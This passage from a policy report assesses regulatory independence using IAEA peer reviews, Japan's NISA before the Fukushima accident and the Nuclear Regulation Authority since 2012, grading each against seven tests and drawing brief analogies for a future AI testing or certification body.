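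| Staff interest | Binding rules cover shares, outside work, job moves and external experts | Rules exist but leave out one or more of these | No rule covers interests in those under assessment |
| Reporting | The body may report to the highest levels and deal with foreign counterparts without clearance | It has only one of these rights, or uses a ministry as a channel that cannot alter its advice | A ministry controls both channels |
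| State operator | The body is outside the operating department and has full powers over it | Both answer to the same minister, or some civilian state activity is beyond the body's reach | The same unit operates and assesses |

The best evidence of independence in practice is a past case in which the right decision went against the interests of someone powerful, because any regulator looks independent while everyone agrees with it. A new body may not have faced such a case. Without one, a body can earn at most a partial score for practice under the outside-pressure test.

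| Test | Pass in practice | Partial in practice | Fail in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The body has obtained information against resistance and forced a correction | It uses its powers unevenly or settles for persuasion | Operators withhold or falsify information without consequences |
| Separation | It decides against promoters' interests when the evidence requires it | Promoters comment on drafts, or staff sometimes join promotional work | Promoters settle its findings, or its staff campaign for the industry |
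| Outside pressure | It has kept an unwelcome finding under real pressure | Its record is mixed, or nobody has tested it | It has dropped or softened findings without new evidence |
| Resources | Its own staff can check the operator's work | Vacancies leave gaps, but staff can still judge outside advice | It has to accept the operator's analysis |
| Staff interest | Staff declare interests and stand aside | Enforcement has gaps, or staff often move straight to the industry | People with a stake in a company assess it |
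| Reporting | It has delivered bad news itself, at home and abroad | It uses its channels only for routine matters | A ministry has blocked or rewritten its advice |
| State operator | It has restrained a state operator | It is more lenient with state operators than with private ones | It defers to the state operator |

Each condition in paragraph 2.8 is a separate "shall" requirement, so a high grade on one of the seven does not offset a low grade on another. A generous budget, for example, does not make up for a minister's power to rewrite the findings.

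### How foreign reviewers apply the requirements

IRRS missions show how experienced regulators use the same requirements. The IAEA organises each mission as a peer review against its safety standards, but only at the host's invitation. In September 2024, the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission were still considering how to host a mission and needed the commissioners to approve their preferred option (Gavrilas 2024, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation*).

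According to the UK government's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission 2019*, reviewers make a recommendation when a change is needed to comply with the IAEA's requirements, and a suggestion when a change may improve the system but is not essential to compliance. They also record good practices, which are arrangements better than those they generally see elsewhere. A recommendation about independence is therefore strong evidence against a pass on the test concerned, while a pass is still possible after a suggestion.

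Some years later, a follow-up team checks what the country has done. Britain's mission in October 2019 produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. By January 2024, Britain had dealt with 19 of the recommendations and 10 of the suggestions, and the returning team added six new findings, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. Canada's reviewers closed 12 of 20 items between 2019 and 2024, according to the *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report* from the Canadian regulator, CNSC.

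These figures show that governments act on much of the reviewers' advice, although the reviewers cannot compel them to. The figures are less informative about independence, because the totals count a missing procedure the same as interference by a minister. Most of the British findings in 2019, for example, concerned regulators' internal processes.

In 2024 the IAEA submitted its own regulator to an IRRS review mission, the first for an organisation that does not belong to a single state, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). The agency uses radiation at laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and an internal regulator oversees their safety. GSR Part 1 is binding on this work because it is part of the IAEA's own operations. The agency's principal objective under its Statute is "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution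 of atomic energy", so the internal regulator works for an organisation that both operates the laboratories and promotes atomic energy.

The team consisted of ten senior regulators from ten countries, two IAEA staff members and an Austrian observer. Over ten days they interviewed staff and watched inspections at a laboratory for insect pest control. The IAEA reported that they found the regulatory programme well established. They also called for a review of whether the regulator had enough money and people, and told it to consider formalising the arrangements that protect its independence.

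In IRRS findings, "consider" is the usual wording of a suggestion, so the team probably saw no breach of the standards. The regulator does less well on the seven tests. If its independence rests on informal arrangements, it earns at most a partial on paper for outside pressure, because a future Director General could change those arrangements without changing a rule. It also earns a partial on the state-operator test, with the agency treated as the state, because it is separate from the laboratories it oversees but answers to the same Director General.

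The reviewers' praise also deserves somewhat less weight because Rafael Grossi, the Director General, had asked for the mission, two of the reviewers worked for him, and the account of their conclusions came from his agency. The good practices the team listed included the decision to invite them.

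## Japan's nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry, 2001 to 2011

Foreign reviewers who visited Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), in June 2007 also gave it a largely favourable review. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's north-east coast. The cores of three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the accident became the standard warning against combining promotion and regulation. NISA's record supports the warning, but moving the agency out of the ministry would not have fixed all its weaknesses.

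### How NISA fitted into the ministry

NISA's origins lay partly in an accident in September 1999, when workers at a small fuel factory in Tokaimura unintentionally started a nuclear chain reaction and two of them died. The Science and Technology Agency, which had licensed the factory, had assessed its hazards poorly and missed breaches of its licence, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to its 2015 report on Fukushima. A general reorganisation of the government, planned before the accident, took effect in January 2001 and created the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which is now responsible for the agency that houses Japan's AI testing institute. METI took charge of both energy supply and the safety of nuclear power plants.

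The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was a special agency within the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which managed nuclear energy policy for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). NISA began with about 260 people, about 90 of them from the Science and Technology Agency, and also oversaw explosives, high-pressure gas and mines. METI's minister delegated nuclear regulation to NISA but personally signed reactor licences, so one politician was responsible for both promoting and licensing nuclear power.

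METI actively promoted nuclear power. Its Nuclear Power National Plan of August 2006 aimed to get new plants built, bring fast breeder reactors into commercial use and help Japanese companies export nuclear equipment. NISA described the plan in its 2007 report to Japan's treaty partners. According to *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a commentary from the Washington research institution Brookings written soon after the Fukushima accident, METI also helped launch a company to sell reactors to developing countries. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, led the venture.

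A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked NISA's licensing work. The prime minister appointed its five members, and from 2001 it belonged to the Cabinet Office, outside METI. It wrote the guides that NISA used to judge licence applications, and it could require NISA to report to it. METI's minister had to consider the commission's opinion on each licence but could reject it. By 2007 the two bodies had never ended up with conflicting positions on a licence. This record gives little evidence that the second check worked, although both bodies may have reached the right answer each time.

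NISA had two kinds of staff, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), which reported on a mission in June of that year. "Policy makers" joined METI after university and changed jobs every two or three years, so an official could move from promoting nuclear power to regulating it and back. "Experts" joined in mid-career, mainly from the private sector, and usually stayed at NISA until they retired. The staff who knew reactors best therefore often had past ties to the industry, and the policy makers' career prospects lay within the ministry.

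Officials could also hope for a job in industry after retirement, a custom called *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"). Brookings mentions a METI director general, apparently Toru Ishida, who went to work for TEPCO. Ishida had headed ANRE, so his case is better evidence of METI's ties to the industry than of pressure on NISA's inspectors.

### What Japan told its partners and reviewers

In September 2010, six months before the accident, the Government of Japan assured the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that it was carrying out the treaty, including the duty to establish or designate a regulator (*National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting*, 2010). NISA prepared the report with help from ANRE and the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' lobbying association. IAEA guidance allows for such input, but Article 8(2) should have separated NISA from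 the promoters and users of nuclear energy, who were instead helping to write the report by which other governments would judge NISA.

The official case for NISA's position was that the law required METI's minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. The IAEA reviewers reported this duty without questioning how well it worked. They concluded that NISA was "effectively independent from ANRE", as the IAEA's standards of the time required, and only suggested that future legislation could make this clearer.

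Their conclusion did not address the most important relationship, which was between NISA and the minister in charge of METI. The same paragraph of their report acknowledges that METI, as well as ANRE, promoted nuclear energy. NISA could have been entirely independent of ANRE and still have depended on the minister in charge of both. The duty to put safety first was also weaker than it sounds, because it applied only when somebody recognised a conflict, and a minister who believed that Japanese plants were already safe would seldom have recognised one.

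The reviewers were ten senior regulators from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator. In six days in Japan, they noticed several of the weaknesses that later proved important. They recommended that Japan clarify the division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. They found that the law allowed inspections only at set times, and that inspectors who wanted more access sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. They also observed that Japan had no binding rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand. Officials thought the existing precautions were sufficient and had asked the companies to prepare for severe accidents voluntarily. The reviewers suggested that NISA continue to develop its approach to such accidents, and a suggestion was a milder finding than a recommendation.

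The reviewers also had the impression that NISA tended to direct and overrule the operators when it should have listened to them, and they urged it to build trust with the industry. Later inquiries described NISA as captured by the industry. Both descriptions can be true if NISA was fussy about equipment tests and paperwork but left the most expensive safety questions to the companies. Its handling of earthquakes and tsunamis fits that pattern.

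Japan acted on only part of the advice. NISA issued guidance on human error in 2008 and started a new inspection system in 2009, which it had begun planning before the mission. NISA stayed inside METI, and the government had not requested the usual follow-up mission by the time of the accident. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) report in *Examining Regulatory Capture* that another IAEA team was still urging Japan in January 2016 to let inspectors go where they wanted at any time.

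### The earthquake check

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its guide on designing reactors to withstand earthquakes. The next day NISA told every operator to check its existing plants against the new guide, a process known as a backcheck. Fukushima Daiichi particularly needed one because experts thought the area had little seismic activity when the government approved the plant's first three reactors in the late 1960s. The designers had allowed for a maximum ground acceleration of 265 gal, roughly a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

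TEPCO sent NISA an interim report on Unit 5 in March 2008, this time assuming a ground acceleration of 600 gal. The report covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other important safety systems, but NISA accepted it the following year. In June 2009 TEPCO submitted equally limited reports on the other five units. The complete reports were due that month, but TEPCO decided internally to postpone them to January 2016.

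NISA knew that the plant needed strengthening but tolerated TEPCO's delay. By March 2011 TEPCO had added no reinforcements to Units 1 to 3, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), from an inquiry that Japan's parliament set up. One reason is that Japan had no legal framework for making old reactors meet new standards, as Kurokawa and Ninomiya point out. Even without one, NISA could have announced that TEPCO had missed its deadline.

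The missing reinforcements may not have contributed to the meltdowns. The parliamentary commission thought the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The other three main Japanese inquiries concluded that the available evidence did not point to critical earthquake damage (Lukner and Sakaki 2013, *Lessons From Fukushima*). The backcheck is therefore better evidence of how NISA treated TEPCO than of what caused the accident.

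### The tsunami warnings

Operators also had to reassess the danger from tsunamis as part of the backcheck. At Fukushima Daiichi, the main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level and the seawater cooling pumps at about 4 metres. From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the buildings could cut off all electricity, and that a wave higher than the official estimate could disable the pumps and damage the reactor cores.

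The official estimate of 5.7 metres for the plant came in 2002 from a method developed by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that the power companies had been improperly involved in choosing the method, and that NISA had adopted it as a standard without examining whether it was valid. NISA therefore judged TEPCO's defences against a figure that the industry had helped to produce.

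People inside TEPCO had reason to doubt the figure. According to a private inquiry that Lukner and Sakaki summarise, one of the company's nuclear engineering departments presented a simulation of a larger tsunami in 2006, and senior managers rejected it as "academic". In 2008 further calculations for the company gave a height of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO did not give NISA that result until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. On 11 March the water around the reactor buildings reached a level of about 14 metres.

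NISA knew enough to act, although it did not have TEPCO's highest estimate. It knew what would happen if water reached the buildings and that TEPCO was putting off countermeasures. It told the company to reconsider its assumptions but gave no specific orders. It also published nothing about these exchanges and kept no record of them, so local officials and independent scientists could not learn that NISA had raised the danger and that TEPCO had done nothing about it.

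TEPCO's arguments for delay were inconsistent. It used biased calculations to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, but also argued that such calculations were too uncertain to justify spending money. A technically confident regulator could have pointed out that great uncertainty about a catastrophic risk is a reason to take precautions.

### Planning for a long loss of power

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. If the plant loses both the electricity grid and its emergency generators, which engineers call a station blackout, most of its cooling systems soon stop working. After other countries introduced rules on station blackouts, Japanese officials discussed revising their guidelines but made no change.

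According to the National Diet of Japan's commission, NISA told the operators that they did not need to consider a station blackout because the probability was low and other measures were in place. It then asked the operators to write a report giving the reasons. The commission obtained evidence of this only by using its legal power to demand information, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

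Japanese regulators had asked the industry to justify decisions in the industry's favour before NISA existed. A working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission made a similar request to power companies in 1992, and the commission released documents about the request in June 2012. The commission, too, had decided in 1991 to leave the details of severe-accident measures to the operators.

After the attacks of September 2001, the American regulator ordered nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of their equipment. NISA did not pass these measures on to TEPCO. The parliamentary commission thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had done so and TEPCO had adopted them. TEPCO's internal inquiry made much the same point, though TEPCO had an interest in sharing the blame.

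By 2010 NISA was leaning towards binding rules on severe accidents, but the utilities' federation lobbied hard to delay them. The companies feared that new rules would help opponents sue them and would require expensive changes at operating plants. NISA had made no such rules when the tsunami struck.

### Favourable speakers at public meetings

NISA sometimes did promotional work itself. The government wanted ordinary reactors to burn fuel containing recycled plutonium, a plan that worried many people living near them. In March 2006 Shikoku Electric received permission to use the fuel at its Ikata plant, and in July 2007 Chubu Electric received permission for its Hamaoka plant, according to the Government of Japan. Within three months of each decision, the government held a public meeting near the plant to discuss the plan.

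In July 2011 both companies disclosed that NISA had asked them beforehand to bring people to these meetings and to arrange for supportive comments from the audience. Chubu said it had encouraged people to attend but had refused to supply them with questions. The following month, an outside panel appointed by METI confirmed that NISA officials had been involved.

The episode is the clearest evidence that NISA's functions were not separate from promotion. It also shows how promotional work can weaken a regulator in its dealings with a particular company, since an agency that has asked a utility for a discreet favour will find it hard to refuse when the utility wants more time for a safety check. The IAEA reviewers, who visited Japan between the two meetings, listed NISA's communication with local residents as a good practice, but they would have had little chance of discovering how some of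 the audience came to attend.

### What the inquiries found

The cabinet, the parliament, a private foundation and TEPCO each investigated the accident. Opposition parties distrusted the cabinet's inquiry and pressed for one under parliament, which passed a law establishing it in October 2011. The parliamentary commission was the first independent commission of its kind in Japan's constitutional history. Its ten members held no government posts, and its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, was a professor of medicine.

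In six months, the commission interviewed 1,167 people in more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews. It held 19 meetings, nearly all of them broadcast online, at which 38 important witnesses testified. Members made nine visits to nuclear plants and sent three teams abroad, and 10,633 residents of the evacuated area answered a survey. The commission had an advantage over the other three inquiries because Parliament could compel the production of documents on its behalf.

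In July 2012 a commission of Japan's National Diet concluded that the Fukushima accident was "manmade" and that all its direct causes had been foreseeable. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called the regulators' supposed independence "a mockery". It described the relationship as a typical case of regulatory capture.

According to the commission, the regulators and the companies had both assured the public for years that nuclear power was safe. A strict new rule would have implied that existing plants were not safe enough, which could have led to lawsuits and shutdowns. NISA and TEPCO therefore shared an interest in not questioning the plants' safety, even without offers of jobs or favours.

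In his foreword to the report, Kurokawa instead traces the disaster to Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority, and suggests that other Japanese people in the same posts might have done no better. This explanation is difficult to test and hard to reconcile with the commission's own conclusion that organisations and regulations were at the root of the problem. Governments can change organisations and regulations much more easily than a national culture.

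The cabinet's inquiry interviewed almost 800 people, mostly in private, and could not compel anyone to cooperate. A chapter of its final report, the Cabinet Secretariat of Japan's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, examined tsunami science, the regulation of severe accidents and the regulators' organisation. According to Lukner and Sakaki, the inquiry was more clearly critical of TEPCO than of the regulators, and it attributed the regulators' failures mainly to their limited size, technical knowledge and authority over the companies. It did not discuss the regulators' close ties to the industry, but it recommended that the next regulator be separate from the promotion of nuclear power.

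The private inquiry, which interviewed more than 300 people, called the disaster man-made and stressed that the utilities were much richer and better informed than their regulators. TEPCO's inquiry maintained that nobody could have foreseen such a large tsunami and that its precautions had passed government inspections. After public criticism, the company withdrew many of these claims in late 2012 and early 2013.

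The IAEA's main report, published in August 2015, was more restrained than the parliamentary commission's. It found that several organisations shared responsibility for safety and that it was not entirely clear which of them could issue binding instructions. Yukiya Amano, the agency's Director General and a former Japanese diplomat, said a major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

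The IAEA was in an awkward position because its own reviewers had found NISA effectively independent in 2007. Its historical annex records that the 2007 mission commended Japan for updating its laws and institutions, but omits the finding on independence. According to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), a team the IAEA sent in May 2011 told the government to overhaul nuclear regulation, and by June the ruling party wanted to remove NISA from METI.

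### Would a separate NISA have acted differently?

Brookings distinguishes three sources of regulatory failure: a lack of resources, poor management or technical knowledge, and capture. It found no evidence that NISA was short of resources. In 2007 NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, its technical support organisation had another 460, and the Nuclear Safety Commission had about 110. Japan had 55 reactors in operation, so the three bodies together had roughly 17 people per reactor.

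The private inquiry's complaint about resources is compatible with these figures. NISA could have had enough people to run its inspections but too few with the expertise to challenge TEPCO's specialists about an earthquake fault, and hiring more generalists would not have solved that problem.

The evidence that NISA lacked competence is much stronger. It accepted the tsunami method on trust, and its career officials changed posts every few years, which made it hard for them to become experts. During the accident, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked whether pumping seawater into Unit 1 could restart the chain reaction. According to the cabinet's inquiry, neither NISA's deputy head nor the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission gave an adequate answer. NISA was supposed to lead the emergency response, but the local emergency centre had no power and TEPCO did not keep NISA informed about conditions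 at the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

A separate NISA might have kept its staff longer, but frequent rotation was a rule across the Japanese government. Taking the agency out of METI would have stopped officials from moving between it and posts that promoted nuclear power, but it would not necessarily have produced more experts.

The Nuclear Safety Commission offers the closest test of the structural explanation, because it dealt with the same industry from outside METI. It did better on earthquakes, writing the stricter 2006 guide that NISA then failed to enforce. But it let operators set their own severe-accident measures and left long blackouts out of its guidelines. Being outside METI also did not stop it from protecting one of the ministry's projects. It was slow to adopt international evacuation standards because, according to the National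 Diet of Japan's commission, it feared that new precautions would alarm residents and turn them against METI's plutonium fuel plan.

The comparison is imperfect because the Nuclear Safety Commission was only an advisory body, and until 2000 its staff belonged to the Science and Technology Agency, which promoted nuclear research. Still, the commission's record suggests that separation alone would have produced a somewhat stricter regulator with many of the same blind spots.

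A stricter regulator might not have prevented the accident either. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state did not have to compensate evacuees for failing to regulate TEPCO. Three of the four judges reasoned that TEPCO, if ordered to act, would probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami it had estimated in 2008. They thought the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction, would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge argued that TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight.

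The dissent seems stronger on this point, because a regulator can demand measures other than a sea wall. If NISA had insisted on the complete backcheck in June 2009, TEPCO would have had to explain its tsunami estimates 21 months before the accident. That was probably too little time to finish a large sea wall, but it was enough to bring in mobile generators and protect some electrical equipment from flooding. The cores might still have melted, but the operators would have had more ways to prevent it.

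METI's double role made the failure more likely but does not fully explain it. The role gave NISA's officials a career reason to avoid trouble and drew NISA into campaigning for the plutonium fuel plan. But a NISA outside METI would still have had weak laws, difficulty challenging TEPCO's experts, and past approvals to defend. An AI compliance certifier would also have past approvals to defend after its first few certificates, whatever ministry it belonged to, because any new doubt about one model might extend to a model it had already approved.

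### NISA on the seven tests

The grades below apply to NISA from 2001 until the accident.

| Test | On paper | In practice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Partial | Partial | NISA had powers under statute, but the law restricted inspections and left severe-accident measures to operators |
| Separation | Fail | Fail | The minister who promoted nuclear power signed the licences, and NISA helped to arrange support at public meetings |
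| Outside pressure | Partial | Fail | A second body reviewed licences, but NISA asked operators to write the case for ignoring long blackouts |
| Resources | Partial | Partial | Officials outside METI set staff numbers, and NISA had many inspectors but too little expertise on tsunamis |
| Staff interest | Partial | Partial | Inspectors had an ethics code, but officials rotated through METI and could hope for jobs in industry |
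| Reporting | Partial | Partial | NISA dealt directly with foreign regulators but advised the cabinet through METI's minister |
| State operator | Partial | No separate grade | NISA was outside the ministry responsible for the state's reactors but did not regulate all of them |

The failing grade for separation on paper contradicts the 2007 reviewers, who found NISA's position consistent with the IAEA's standards. A partial grade requires a law that shields the regulator's decisions from promoters. Japan's law told METI's minister to put safety first, but it left the decisions with that minister, who was also the chief promoter. The minister could have rejected NISA's advice on a licence without breaking any rule about who was entitled to decide.

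NISA's practice was worse than its rules on only one test, resistance to outside pressure. The rules earn a partial rating, even though NISA's head had no fixed term, because the Nuclear Safety Commission's review made it harder for a minister to distort a licensing decision quietly. But the review gave little protection once a plant was running, and most of the pressure on NISA concerned plants that were already licensed.

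NISA's handling of dishonest operators shows that its legal authority sometimes worked in practice. After TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records, five senior executives resigned and parliament strengthened the law. When more falsification came to light, NISA ordered the utilities to search their past records for similar cases, and the IAEA reviewers praised this search for uncovering incidents that companies had concealed. NISA could therefore get information from operators when a scandal gave it public support. The earthquake backcheck involved no scandal, and TEPCO changed its own deadline without penalty.

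Conflicts of interest were also a problem beyond NISA's own staff. When the government convened a panel to revise nuclear standards in 2005, 11 of its 19 members came from the nuclear industry, according to Brookings. Some industry members were probably unavoidable, since few other people in Japan understood the technology, but nothing required them to be a majority. NISA does not get a failing grade here because the panel was writing standards, not assessing its members' own plants.

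The state-operator test concerns reactors that belonged to the Japanese state. A public research agency ran Monju, an experimental fast breeder reactor that had been out of service since a sodium leak in 1995. That agency answered to the education and science ministry, so NISA was outside the operating department when it assessed Monju before test operation resumed in May 2010. But the ministry itself regulated research reactors, and it also supervised the agency that ran many of them. It therefore had the same conflict of interest as METI, and NISA had no authority over that part of the state's nuclear programme.

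## Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority since 2012

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and gave its work to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a five-member commission with its own staff. The NRA also took over the work of the Nuclear Safety Commission and the education ministry's oversight of research reactors. Parliament passed the founding law in June 2012, two weeks before its own commission of inquiry reported on the accident.

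### A commission attached to the Environment Ministry

METI's minister used to sign reactor licences, but the NRA's commissioners now grant or refuse them in their own name. The English text of the law (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012) describes the NRA as an "external organ" of the Environment Ministry, a legal form for bodies that belong to a ministry but make their own decisions. The NRA can issue its own regulations, make safety recommendations to other ministries, and require those ministries to report how they responded.

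The Environment Ministry is not entirely neutral about nuclear power, because it is responsible for cutting Japan's greenhouse gas emissions and reactors emit very little. But it does not run energy policy, and its minister cannot direct the commissioners' decisions. Parliament seems to have been unsure about placing the NRA under the ministry. A supplementary provision, translated in the Stimson Center's *Act No. 47 for Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2024), required the government to consider within three years whether to move the NRA to the Cabinet Office, but it has remained under the ministry.

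The prime minister appoints the chairman and the four commissioners with the consent of both houses of parliament. They serve five-year terms and can be reappointed. The prime minister must dismiss a member who goes bankrupt, receives a prison sentence or takes a job with a nuclear company. The prime minister can also dismiss a member for incapacity or misconduct, after hearing the NRA's opinion and with the consent of both houses, but not for an unwelcome decision about a reactor.

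The protection was weaker at the start. To stagger the terms, the law gave two of the first four commissioners two years and the other two three years, and the prime minister decided who got which. Both commissioners with two-year terms left in September 2014, and the government gave one of their seats to Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had been a director of the industry's association until 2012. The law allowed this because it excludes only people who work for the industry when they are appointed.

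The law also requires the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to publish rules on industry donations to its commissioners. In a resolution that the NRA has posted, the lower house asked for a ban on donations during commissioners' terms and disclosure of any from the three years before. It also asked that the NRA publish how many of a commissioner's former students had taken jobs with each nuclear company.

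### The no-return rule

Most of the NRA's first employees came from METI, and any who expected to go back would have had a reason to avoid offending it. In February 2012 the government planned to prohibit only seven senior officials from returning to ministries that promoted nuclear power, apparently because it feared that officials would refuse to join the agency if they could not return. Sekine's *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* reported that 354 METI employees would make up more than 70% of the initial staff, and that the agency expected to hire only 12 people of its own in the first year.

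Parliament instead applied the no-return rule to all staff, but allowed exceptions for "particularly unavoidable" reasons during the first five years. It had reason to be strict, since a senior official at Japan's financial regulator had returned to the Finance Ministry in 2009, even though the regulator had adopted a similar rule for its top officials when it separated from the ministry in 1998.

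The rule does not stop METI officials from joining the NRA or rising within it. In July 2022, former METI officials filled the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat. This is weak evidence that METI controlled the NRA, since staff from NISA, the previous regulator, were bound to become senior eventually. But it shows how long a new regulator can depend on its predecessor's staff.

The rule also does not cover people on loan from companies. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by an anti-nuclear group, found that such people worked in the NRA's licensing departments and regional offices. CNIC acknowledged that they were a small share of the NRA's 1,064 staff in 2025 but said their number had grown considerably since 2012. They are not allowed to handle their own employer's business, but a borrowed engineer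 who reviews another company's reactor may help set a precedent that the employer will later have to meet. An AI testing institute that borrowed staff from developers would have the same problem.

The law required the government to strengthen the NRA's expertise by abolishing NISA's technical support organisation and moving its employees into the NRA. The government did so in March 2014, and the NRA gained specialists who could question operators directly. But the merger also removed the separation that the IAEA recommends between a regulator and a dedicated support organisation, so the specialists now work for the body whose decisions their findings may contradict.

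### Decisions against operators

The NRA has restrained operators that the state owns or controls. In November 2015 it told the education minister that the public agency running the Monju reactor was unfit to do so and that the minister should find another operator. A year later the government decided to close Monju. In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO, in which the state has held a majority since 2012, from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. It lifted the ban in December 2023.

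In November 2024 the NRA refused a restart application for the first time under the standards introduced after Fukushima. It could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga 2 reactor, and Japanese rules forbid important safety equipment above active faults. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, had applied nine years earlier. During the review, the NRA discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents. The refusal is good evidence of independence because it left the company with only one reactor that might still operate, and the company's shareholders include Japan's largest utilities.

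The NRA's record on deadlines is mixed. Each plant must build a backup facility from which staff could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack. In 2019 the NRA refused to give utilities more time, and Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai in March 2020 because its facility was not ready. In August 2026, however, the NRA decided to count the five years allowed for construction from the start of the reactor's operation instead of from the approval of construction plans. The change lets the Onagawa 2 reactor run past December, when it would otherwise have had to stop, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

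On the day RYT9 reported the later deadline for backup facilities, a council chaired by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi adopted a policy calling for the maximum use of nuclear power (Ohno, 2026, *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package*). The Nuclear Regulation Authority's commissioners had already accepted the proposal in April, according to a paper from its secretariat, so the timing does not show that politicians dictated the decision. But the later deadline lets reactors run longer without a backup facility, and utilities have learned that deadlines can be extended.

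### Private talks about reactor lifetimes

The clearest failure of separation since 2012 concerned the limit on reactors' operating lifetimes, which Japanese law set at 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. In August 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked officials to consider longer lifetimes. On 28 September the NRA's new chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, publicly told the secretariat to invite METI's energy agency to explain its plans.

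The secretariat had already started work. Matsukubo (2022), of CNIC, found from leaked documents that it had assigned three officials to the subject on 1 September. The RNA News editorial *Credible nuclear regulation needs independence, transparency* (2023) reports that the secretariat held a press briefing in late December about its closed-door meetings with the energy agency. The law requires "thorough disclosure" of the information the NRA holds, but the NRA's rules on publishing meeting records covered meetings with companies, not with other ministries. The NRA extended the rules to ministries in early 2023.

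When the energy agency presented its plan on 5 October, Yamanaka called the operating period a policy decision, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. This is reasonable, since a regulator can judge whether an old reactor is safe without deciding how long the country should rely on it. The commissioners might well have reached that position on their own, but because their staff had first discussed the matter privately with the promoters, outsiders could not know whether they had.

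In February 2023 four commissioners voted for new safety rules that would allow reactors to operate beyond 60 years. Akira Ishiwatari, the commissioner responsible for earthquake and tsunami reviews, voted against them. Such a split was very unusual, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Regulators approve reactor operations beyond 60 years by vote* (2023). Ishiwatari objected that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not improve safety. Commissioner Tomoyuki Sugiyama voted in favour but complained that an outside deadline had rushed the discussion.

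The reform moved the limit on reactor lifetimes into a law administered by METI, the ministry that promotes nuclear power, and allowed operators to exclude some of the time their reactors had spent shut down. The NRA can still stop an unsafe reactor, and from a reactor's 30th year it must now approve the plan for managing ageing at least once a decade. Its checks on old reactors may therefore be stricter than before, but METI now administers the fixed limit.

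### Slow reviews and falsified data

Utilities and many politicians have the opposite complaint, that the NRA is slow and costly. The NRA gave its first main safety approval to the Sendai reactors in September 2014, 14 months after Kyushu Electric applied. Hokkaido Electric applied for Tomari 3 in the same month as Kyushu Electric but waited until July 2025 for approval. An idle reactor still needs staff and maintenance, and its owner has to replace the electricity it would have produced.

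Some critics object to the commissioners reviewing technical details themselves. They would prefer that the secretariat draft decisions and the commissioners rule on the drafts, as they say happens in the United States. This might save time, but it would give more influence to the secretariat, the part of the NRA with the closest ties to METI.

According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, a committee recommended in 2026 matching the depth of regulation to the risk and extending the intervals between periodic inspections. The committee also wanted the NRA to move on from restoring public trust and become more efficient. IAEA reviewers support matching regulation to risk, and concentrating on the largest risks need not make reactors less safe.

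A long review may not be the regulator's fault, and it may not be thorough either. Chubu Electric applied between 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, where experts expect a very large earthquake. The company told the NRA that it had estimated the strongest shaking by simulating 20 seismic waves and using the one closest to the average. Employees had actually picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

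A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Staff felt pressured by senior management to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). After the committee reported in September 2026, Chubu Electric's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its applications to restart the Hamaoka units. It submitted an improvement plan in November, according to Nippon.com's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

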